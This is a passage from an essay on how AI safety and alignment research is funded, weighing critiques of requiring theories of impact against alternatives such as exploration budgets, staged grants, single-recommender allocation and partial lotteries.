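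New funders of foundational work have also appeared, but they are small. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction from people, gave $132,000 in its first round to eight of more than 100 applicants. So at least some people want to do this work and can't get paid for it, although nobody outside the fund knows how good the unfunded applications were.

### How Arb Research counted

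According to its *Methodology* page, Arb Research searched for papers with phrases such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 known safety researchers, and posts on the main alignment forums. It filtered more than 3,000 links with the help of a language model, sorted them by hand into about 70 agendas, and asked 50 researchers to check the entries in their own areas.

The same person can appear under several agendas, so the estimates don't add up to the size of the field. The reviewers used only public information and moved agendas with no public output that year out of the main list. This makes legible work look more dominant than it is. The method would miss a theorist who spends two years on a problem and publishes nothing, which is the kind of researcher critics worry about.

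The reviews don't reliably show which agendas are growing, either. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024, partly because the team searched harder. The team also split and merged many agendas, so an agenda can shrink from one year to the next without anyone leaving it.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted people organisation by organisation instead. It found about 600 people in technical safety research, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 in non-technical work, up from 100. The technical total of 600 is hard to reconcile with Arb Research's figure of more than 500 for iterative alignment alone. The lower count probably includes only teams that work full-time on safety, while Arb Research includes people who train commercial models. When a reader asked why the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, the analyst agreed that they might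 be too low.

### Is anyone working on aligning superintelligence?

In June 2026 two people who work on AI safety posted *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, after meeting someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working out how to align AI far more capable than people. Their short list of those doing so consisted of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which follows a research bet by Paul Christiano, and probably a new organisation called Sequent, along with parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered people at universities or working alone. They classed evaluations, control, policy and most other safety work as indirect.

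One commenter, who considers ARC's work some of the most promising, thought the post greatly overstated the problem. The commenter would count research on supervising AI, on how training generalises, and on interpretability as alignment work, for a total of "a few hundred people". The commenter thought that even deliberately training misaligned models to study them might be one of the best ways to work on alignment, because better measurement could be most of the work alignment requires.

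Another commenter asked why the post counted ARC's speculative form of interpretability but not the work of people building on current methods, and said it seemed as if any contact with today's best models disqualified a researcher. A third found it odd that the post included DeepMind's work on debate but left out similar methods, since debate doesn't scale indefinitely either. The same person noted that the post didn't distinguish methods meant for AI of any ability from methods meant only for the first superintelligent systems, though aligning only those first systems may be a much easier problem.

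One commenter tried to defend the narrow count but wasn't sure how much of their own argument to accept. They argued that we may learn little about superintelligence from methods that work on current models, and that a researcher who wants to align current models will naturally choose methods that depend on those models being weak. The post's two writers later added that its original title had been needlessly provocative and that they weren't confident about where to draw the line. They had never said the situation was a mistake, and neither works on alignment.

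The number of people working on the hardest version of the problem could be a few dozen or a few hundred, depending on which work you count. Critics who cite the lower count as evidence that funders have driven people away from this problem first need to show that the other researchers in the higher count aren't working on it.

### Easy problems and visible results

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth says that most of the field is streetlighting, meaning that it works on easier problems rather than the most important ones. He takes this as given, links to other posts for the arguments, and writes mainly about the cause.

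Wentworth imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate. He has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work has made a catastrophe less likely.

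A few rounds of grant renewals can shift a field heavily toward easy problems. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough to show for another grant. After three years, one or two people are left on the hard problems and about 26 on the easy ones, so about 95% of those who remain work on easy problems, even though no funder set out to favour them. New trainees will also find far more mentors for the easy problems.

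Besides blaming funders, Wentworth thinks many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier within seconds. They justify the choice later, for example by saying that their work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the harder problems. He also argues that an AI company's chief executive will tend to adopt whichever safety expert's views are easiest to reconcile with building AI quickly. His main complaint is that the field recruits too many ordinary science undergraduates from student clubs, when it needs people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

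Dropping impact stories wouldn't obviously help with any of this. Bob keeps his funding because he has results, and a reviewer who pressed him on how they would help with far more capable AI might be the only person to notice the problem. But the same reviewer would probably have given up on Alice sooner, since she had neither results nor a clear way to get them. Wentworth himself says that the selection he describes would also happen if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show that the field has gone wrong.

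### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives a different reason to worry about popular agendas. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may allow it despite an illegible problem they haven't noticed. Dai concludes that working on very legible problems has little value and may do harm, because it brings the release forward.

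Suppose a company won't release a powerful AI until it has solved a legible problem, which would take it three years alone or two with help from safety researchers. An illegible problem needs five years of work. The company will release the AI too early either way, but if the researchers help, they have one year less to work on the illegible problem or persuade the company that it exists.

*Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some of Dai's examples. One is that AI may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on it for safety research. Another is that people tend to neglect risks when they are trying to do good. Either would be hard to turn into a two-year project with a measurable result, and a reviewer who wants a clear path to impact would probably prefer a proposal for a better lie detector.

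Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting to release an AI until they have solved the problems they can see. One reader doubted this, expecting competition to make companies release an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the reader is right, solving legible problems early makes the release safer without making it happen sooner.

Reviewers could also apply Dai's distinction to impact stories by asking whether a company would solve the problem anyway. If they took that question seriously, they might give less money to legible problems than they do now.

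### Kulveit's group

One of the few accounts of working outside the popular agendas comes from Kulveit's group, which withheld its capabilities ideas and continued to work on theory. The group had trouble raising money from 2023 to 2025. Kulveit thinks it would have grown, and its members would have become richer and better known, if it had worked on getting more out of language models. It has been growing fairly fast since the start of 2026.

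A commenter who looked at funding records found about $2 million in grants to the group, mostly through SFF and more recently from Coefficient Giving. The group's later growth doesn't fit well with the idea that large funders won't pay for unusual work. But the total on Manifund's list more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so the funders may have had more money. Funders could also have overlooked the group's restraint whether or not they asked for an impact story.

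### Other reasons agendas grow

AI companies hire people to make their products behave well, which by itself could explain why iterative alignment is so large. Companies also influence research in ways that have nothing to do with impact stories. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), a former OpenAI employee says policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble publishing a project were less willing to start it.

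Empirical work has also become much easier. Ten years ago nobody could study how a language model reasons about being tested, because no model did. In the discussion of the June post, one commenter argued that theory is in a slump because companies have built very capable AI without a theory of intelligence, so it's hard to see where a theory of alignment would fit. Another replied that ARC's theory is meant for language models, but agreed that incremental work looks more attractive as AI improves, because today's practical problems become more like the long-term ones people worry about. Researchers might have moved toward empirical work even if every funder had given them money without asking them to justify their research.

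Prestige also affects which agendas grow. Dan Hendrycks attributes the rise of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of the grantmakers associated with them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave a more lighthearted explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Interpretability kept growing after Segerie criticized nearly all of its theories of impact, which suggests that its popularity didn't depend much on how sound those theories were.

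One funder supplies most of the philanthropic money, and a few agendas have most of the people, but nobody has shown that the funding drew people to those agendas, let alone that theories of impact were the reason. Funders may instead back an agenda because good people already work on it. A better test would be to track the 21 research areas on Coefficient Giving's 2025 list, along with similar areas left off it, and see whether researchers moved into the listed areas after the list appeared. This would require counting the researchers in both groups the same way every year, which existing reviews don't do.

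### Grants to strangers and grants to friends

Funders have good reasons to ask for a theory of impact, even if this narrows the field. Many answer to donors or taxpayers, and all of them need a way to compare applicants they don't know. In 2026 a small programme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Its reviewers endorsed 91 and it funded 33.

The obvious alternative to requiring a theory of impact is for funders to support people they already trust. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, describes a field in which funders and researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities. Alex Altair, who recently chose new members for Dovetail, told the magazine that taking on someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Most people do the same. If a funder drops its written criteria,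 a newcomer from another country may lose the only route to a grant that doesn't depend on personal connections.

Written criteria don't remove a funder's power, though. SFF recommended a grant to Wentworth in September 2026 and publicly withdrew it a few days later because of his public statements. The head of the company that runs SFF's process also admitted that confusion in that year's round had left some applicants without money that evaluators recommended for them.

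Most of the money doesn't go through open competitions. Only six of the thirteen funders on Manifund's list take general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls for some kinds of work but usually finds its grants through its own research. Applicants' written theories of impact therefore affect less of the field than critics suggest, and published criteria help fewer researchers whom funders don't already know than defenders hope. When a funder looks for projects itself, its staff may have a theory of impact in mind before they speak to any researchers.

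## Ways to keep scrutiny and leave room for exploration

People who accept some of the criticisms have proposed weakening the impact requirement or replacing it with other tests. Funders and research leads have tried several of these ideas but have rarely measured how the research changed.

### Exploring first and justifying later

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind lets researchers on exploratory projects put off part of the impact story. Its rules work like this:

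1. The researcher starts in a setting that could be useful for several reasons, such as a released model that sometimes deceives people. Tiny language models don't qualify, because their quirks may not carry over to better ones, so a project on them needs a stronger case from the start.
2. The researcher sets a time limit and follows their curiosity until then, stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is.
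3. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that shows the insight is real. They can choose the task to fit what they found, and a correct prediction about how the model will behave is enough.
4. A researcher who can't find a task drops the project or extends it once, with another fixed limit.

These rules respond to the criticism that requiring theories of impact suppresses exploration. In one project the team supervised, two trainees compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The trainees guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack and correct itself, but didn't do so at the right times. This led to a test that nobody could have named at the start of the project. They built a hybrid in which the ordinary model wrote the answers and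 the reasoning model only triggered backtracking, and it recovered much of the reasoning model's performance.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda defends the team's two-week target by arguing that most possible projects aren't fruitful, so researchers need something that "helps you fail fast".

Some good projects take longer than a two-week limit with one two-week extension would allow. A trainee project that Jack Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They thought of a practical test only after that, which was to check whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to trick. Under the limit, they might have had to stop before finding the pattern.

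DeepMind's team accepts that work such as designing new kinds of network needs a longer limit. It also says researchers can treat the limit as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas. That is much more lenient than allowing a single extension, and a supervisor could reach opposite decisions about the same project depending on which version they used.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks an agenda is promising if it could become useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its results look very limited today. A two-week test can't detect that kind of promise. The team responds by limiting the time spent on each approach and then trying another on the same problem. This works only if bad approaches fail quickly. The team says its rules come from experience with many projects, but it describes only a few examples and gives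 no success rate.

### Setting aside a share for exploration

A funder could also award a fixed share of its money without requiring a theory of impact, or a research lead could do the same with a share of working time. The best-known examples come from companies. Since 1948, 3M has let its technical staff spend up to 15% of their time on projects they choose themselves. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit Google. Google's employees therefore still had to think about impact, but they didn't have to convince anyone else of it.

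The nearest example in alignment is a set of unrestricted donations. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended $923,150 in grants in April 2019, including $250,000 (27%) for three organisations to spend as they liked. The largest donation, $150,000, went to a group that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI and Ought, the two that worked on alignment, received $50,000 each, together about 11% of all the grants.

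The fund still gave reasons for these donations. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, compared MIRI's aims to the work of Turing and Shannon, and thought MIRI would often be right to do things he couldn't see the point of. The fund therefore needed an explanation of how MIRI as a whole would have an impact, but not one for each project.

If a funder reserves a fixed share of its budget for exploration, exploratory projects compete with one another instead of with projects whose use is obvious, such as a lie detector. The share has to pay for enough projects, though. If one exploratory project in 20 succeeds, a funder who supports only one has a 5% chance of a success, while a funder who supports ten has about a 40% chance of at least one. A small funder's exploration budget will therefore usually look like a waste of money, even if it is a good bet. The funder also needs a way to choose among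 the exploratory projects.

### Small grants first

A funder can ask for little justification at the start and more once there is work to evaluate. The Long-Term Future Fund did this with Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software. It gave him $20,000 in one round and $70,000 a few months later, mainly to hire an engineer. By the second grant, he had begun testing the software, and several organisations had asked for features. Habryka still worried that few people would use the software.

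In the same round, Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, although Habryka had read only a little of her work. If she applied again in six months, he wanted to read much more of it and learn how she had chosen her questions and how they related to AI forecasting. She would therefore have to defend her choices after trying them out. This should help researchers who find it hard to explain a project before they begin. NIH reviewers also seemed more welcoming to new ideas once they had seen some results.

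Gooen said the security of his first grant had made him more ambitious. A researcher who has to show results in six months may instead choose an easier problem, as Wentworth fears. Being able to stop a bad project also helps a funder only if it can recognise one.

Imagine 100 theoretical projects, of which ten will turn out well. The first six months of each costs $50,000 and the rest costs $150,000.

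| Review after six months | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every project continues | $20 million | 10 | $2 million |
| Reviewers keep 8 of the 10 good projects and 36 of the other 90 | $11.6 million | 8 | $1.45 million |
| Reviewers can't tell them apart and keep half of each | $12.5 million | 5 | $2.5 million |

Reviewers who can't judge unfinished mathematics may well be guessing. If they are, the funder would do better to pay for fewer projects and let them all finish.

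### Backing the person

In 2019 Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student who supported himself by teaching, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for money so that he could spend more time on alignment. He had been working on impact measures, which are ways to stop an AI from changing its surroundings much more than its task requires. For example, an AI told to make paperclips should make a few thousand and then stop.

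The fund recommended $30,000, even though Habryka thought this research was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems. He liked that Turner had read many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them in public, started on a real problem before he had studied everything, and asked for criticism early. Habryka wrote that the grant endorsed Turner's process and not his research direction.

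This grant still depended partly on a case for impact. Habryka set aside his own doubts because alignment researchers he trusted, and had talked to, believed that case and were excited about impact measures. He said that without their support he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.

Turner responded by asking publicly why people were pessimistic, and listed some possible reasons. The problem might be too hard, for instance, or companies under competitive pressure might abandon a safeguard that slowed their AI down. The fund had already recommended the grant, so he had little to lose by being frank.

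Turner later worked on language models. In 2023 he and several colleagues showed that they could steer a model by adding the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts. Lindsey's team used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the grant helped keep Turner in the field, it had a benefit that nobody reviewing impact measures could have predicted. But Turner might have stayed anyway, and this is one success among many grants to promising people.

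Other grants in the round show the drawbacks of judging people. Alex Zhu, another of the fund's managers, recommended three $30,000 grants for theoretical alignment research, partly because he learned a lot whenever he talked to the researchers. He had founded a software company with one of them. Habryka lived in the same house as another recipient, which made him more hesitant to recommend the grant. Both managers disclosed these connections, which helps readers judge the decisions but doesn't help applicants whom no manager has met.

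The Howard Hughes investigators also did well with more freedom, but most of them already had strong records. A funder that supports students has much less past work to judge them by.

### Letting one supporter decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) can fund a project that most of its recommenders dislike, because it doesn't average their scores. Each recommender states how valuable it would be to give more money to each applicant. A computer program then goes through the recommenders in turn, assigning money according to each one's valuations. If six recommenders had $600,000 to divide equally, one of them could direct $100,000 to a theoretical project that the other five would reject.

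This answers part of the complaint that funders have too much power, because an applicant needs to convince only one recommender. The main donors still make the final decision, though, and a strange project gets no recommendation if no recommender shares its assumptions.

A small donor who works in a narrow area may understand a conceptual project that a general grantmaker can't follow, or know an excellent researcher who has no credentials. Such a donor could save a tenth of their income and give it away only once or twice a year, when they find an opportunity they can judge unusually well. An impact story with many difficult steps is then less of a handicap, because the donor already knows the background.

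Most of these bets will fail, which is discouraging for someone who makes one a year. Ten friends could agree to share the credit for one another's donations, so that a single failure would matter less to each of them. The more serious danger is that one mistaken donor can fund a harmful project that everyone else has refused to fund.

### Ngo's standards

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) suggested judging research by two criteria that a reviewer can assess before knowing its effects. The first is whether the research deals with a model's worst behaviour, which may be rare, and not just its average performance. The second is whether it tries to understand how the model thinks, not just what it does. Agent foundations does best on both criteria, and building larger models does worst.

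Two years later, in *What just happened?*, Ngo says research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. A researcher could meet this standard without predicting how AI companies will use the results, so they have less opportunity to make up a flattering story.

However, a funder who adopted Ngo's criteria would still be imposing a view about which research matters. A project to build a cheap monitor for today's AI agents would score badly on scientific depth, yet Rohin Shah thinks such work might be what prevents a catastrophe.

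Integrity is also hard to judge. Ngo gives more weight to criticising powerful people when few others will than to charitable donations or a vegan diet, which he doesn't think are good evidence of integrity. He mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about AI. Jan Kulveit replied that people noticed Kokotajlo because he had worked at OpenAI, and that someone with even more integrity might have refused to join and stayed unknown. A funder who judges people by their public statements can also punish them for those statements, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did when it withdrew Wentworth's grant.

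Ngo's other proposal, which would be easier to adopt, is that people making important decisions say publicly which beliefs those decisions depend on. They should also say so if a belief turns out to be false or if the decision no longer depends on it. Ngo wants individuals to do this in their own names, because it is often unclear who is responsible for a group statement.

Christiano, for example, could have written in 2017 that his case for RLHF depended on debate or amplification working on fairly small models. When neither did, others could have asked why the team was continuing. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective in 2023 but finds it defensive, and he complains that almost none of the other most influential people in the field have written one.

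Stating the belief behind a project would suit exploratory research too, because the belief doesn't have to be about impact. In 2023 a researcher could have written, "I'm working on sparse autoencoders because I think most neurons mix several concepts." Cammarata's results would now be a reason to reconsider. Writing down such a belief takes a few minutes, but nobody seems to have tested whether people who do it are more likely to change course.

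### Asking only about harm

A funder could ask only whether a project might speed up dangerous capabilities, not how it will help. This would let researchers follow their curiosity while addressing one of the defenders' strongest worries. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar when it gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety. Habryka was comfortable checking this grant less thoroughly than the others because it was the smallest and seemed unlikely to do much harm. The closest thing to a trial of this approach is the Stanford panel on risks to society, which many researchers said had influenced their projects.

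The main difficulty is that so much alignment research could advance capabilities. *Defining alignment research* points out that even methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows could help it use that knowledge. If reviewers rejected every project with some risk, they would have little left to fund. To weigh the risk against the likely benefit instead, they would have to ask for an impact story so they could estimate that benefit.

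A commenter on Ngo's essay suggests that theorists could begin with questions whose answers wouldn't help anyone build an agent, just as people assembling a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last. The commenter thinks this is still partly right, but that there may no longer be time to do the work in the safest order.

A harm check also does nothing about useless research. It would probably have let through most of the work on sparse autoencoders.

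### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the bad proposals and chance decides among some or all of the rest. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, did this in a scheme for daring ideas called Experiment!:

1. Staff checked that each application fitted the scheme.
2. A jury read the applications without the applicants' names and rejected the weak ones.
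3. The jury chose its favourites, which received funding.
4. The other good applications went into a lottery, which the foundation's legal officer oversaw.

The lottery gave a chance to projects that the jury found respectable but unconvincing, and reviewers may see an unfamiliar impact story the same way. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an evaluation that the foundation commissioned. Grant recipients became more diverse, with more women and more early-career researchers. Projects that won the lottery produced about as many publications and patent applications as those the jury picked.

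On these measures, the jury gained nothing by choosing favourites among the good proposals. Every lottery winner had already passed the jury's quality check, so the evaluation doesn't show that reviewers are useless. Counts of papers and patents also can't show which group produced the best ideas.

The European Research Council, the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used lotteries too. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out a flaw in the most common design, which gives every proposal that meets a minimum standard the same chance. If the minimum is 6 and all the reviewers score one proposal 9 and another 6, the funder may pay for the worse one and reject the better one. The Volkswagen Foundation reduced this risk by letting the jury fund its favourites first.

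Another German foundation holds its lottery before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its grants for innovation in university teaching. In 2024 the foundation received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters. It drew 500 of them and let those applicants submit full proposals, from which reviewers chose 152 projects.

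An outline took about 11 hours of work and a full proposal about 72, counting collaborators' time. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in staff time, and would have cost €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to write a full proposal had done so. The second figure comes from a simulation that relies partly on applicants' guesses about whether they would have applied.

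Women received 47% of the grants in each of the two lottery years, up from 38% the year before. The lottery itself may not have caused the increase, because the foundation had previously considered applications in the order they arrived, which may have put off people with less free time. Applicants were almost evenly split on whether they preferred the lottery or ordinary review. Most liked the reduced workload, but most also thought ordinary review was fairer and would select better projects.

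Alignment funders could easily run a lottery after review. Grantmaking.ai, for example, could have chosen its 33 grants at random from the 91 applications its reviewers endorsed. Each application would have had a 36% chance of funding, and the programme could later have compared the winners with the losers. A lottery before review would be riskier, because it could eliminate the only researcher working on an important problem.

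### One project under three schemes

An invented example shows how much these schemes differ. A mathematician wants $200,000 to spend two years studying under what conditions an AI that trains its own successor will pass on its willingness to let people shut it down. She expects to need about a year to find the right definitions.

| Scheme | What she has to say | When the funder can stop her |
|---|---|---|
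| Eight-week time limit, extended once | At the start, why the question matters on several views of how AI will develop. At the end, a prediction she has tested, perhaps on a small model that trains another | After 8 or 16 weeks |
| Small first grant | At the start, what she hopes to have after six months and what would make her give up. At the review, what she has found and why she still thinks the question is a good one | After six months |
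| Harm check and partial lottery | At the start, what she will study, why she is able to do it, and whether the results could help someone build more capable AI | Only before she begins |

The eight-week limit suits her badly, even though it is four times DeepMind's target. She would have to produce a test long before she expected to have her definitions. She might switch to an easier question that gives a quick prediction, which is the kind of drift critics fear.

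The small first grant gives her more room to explore, but the reviewers will see only half-finished definitions. If they can follow the mathematics, they may notice that one of her assumptions makes the problem trivial and save the funder $150,000. Otherwise, they may just count her papers. Waiting a full year would give them more to judge, but the funder would then spend $100,000 on each project before it could stop any of them.

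A lottery grant lets a researcher work on her own question for two years without having to say how anyone will use the answer. But if 35 acceptable projects compete for five grants, she has only a one in seven chance of getting one. If she wins and gets stuck in the third month, only she can decide to stop.

A funder could combine these schemes by drawing lots for six-month grants and reviewing each project before funding the rest of the work. The funder could also repeat the harm check at that review, when the researcher would know much more about what the results might allow others to build.
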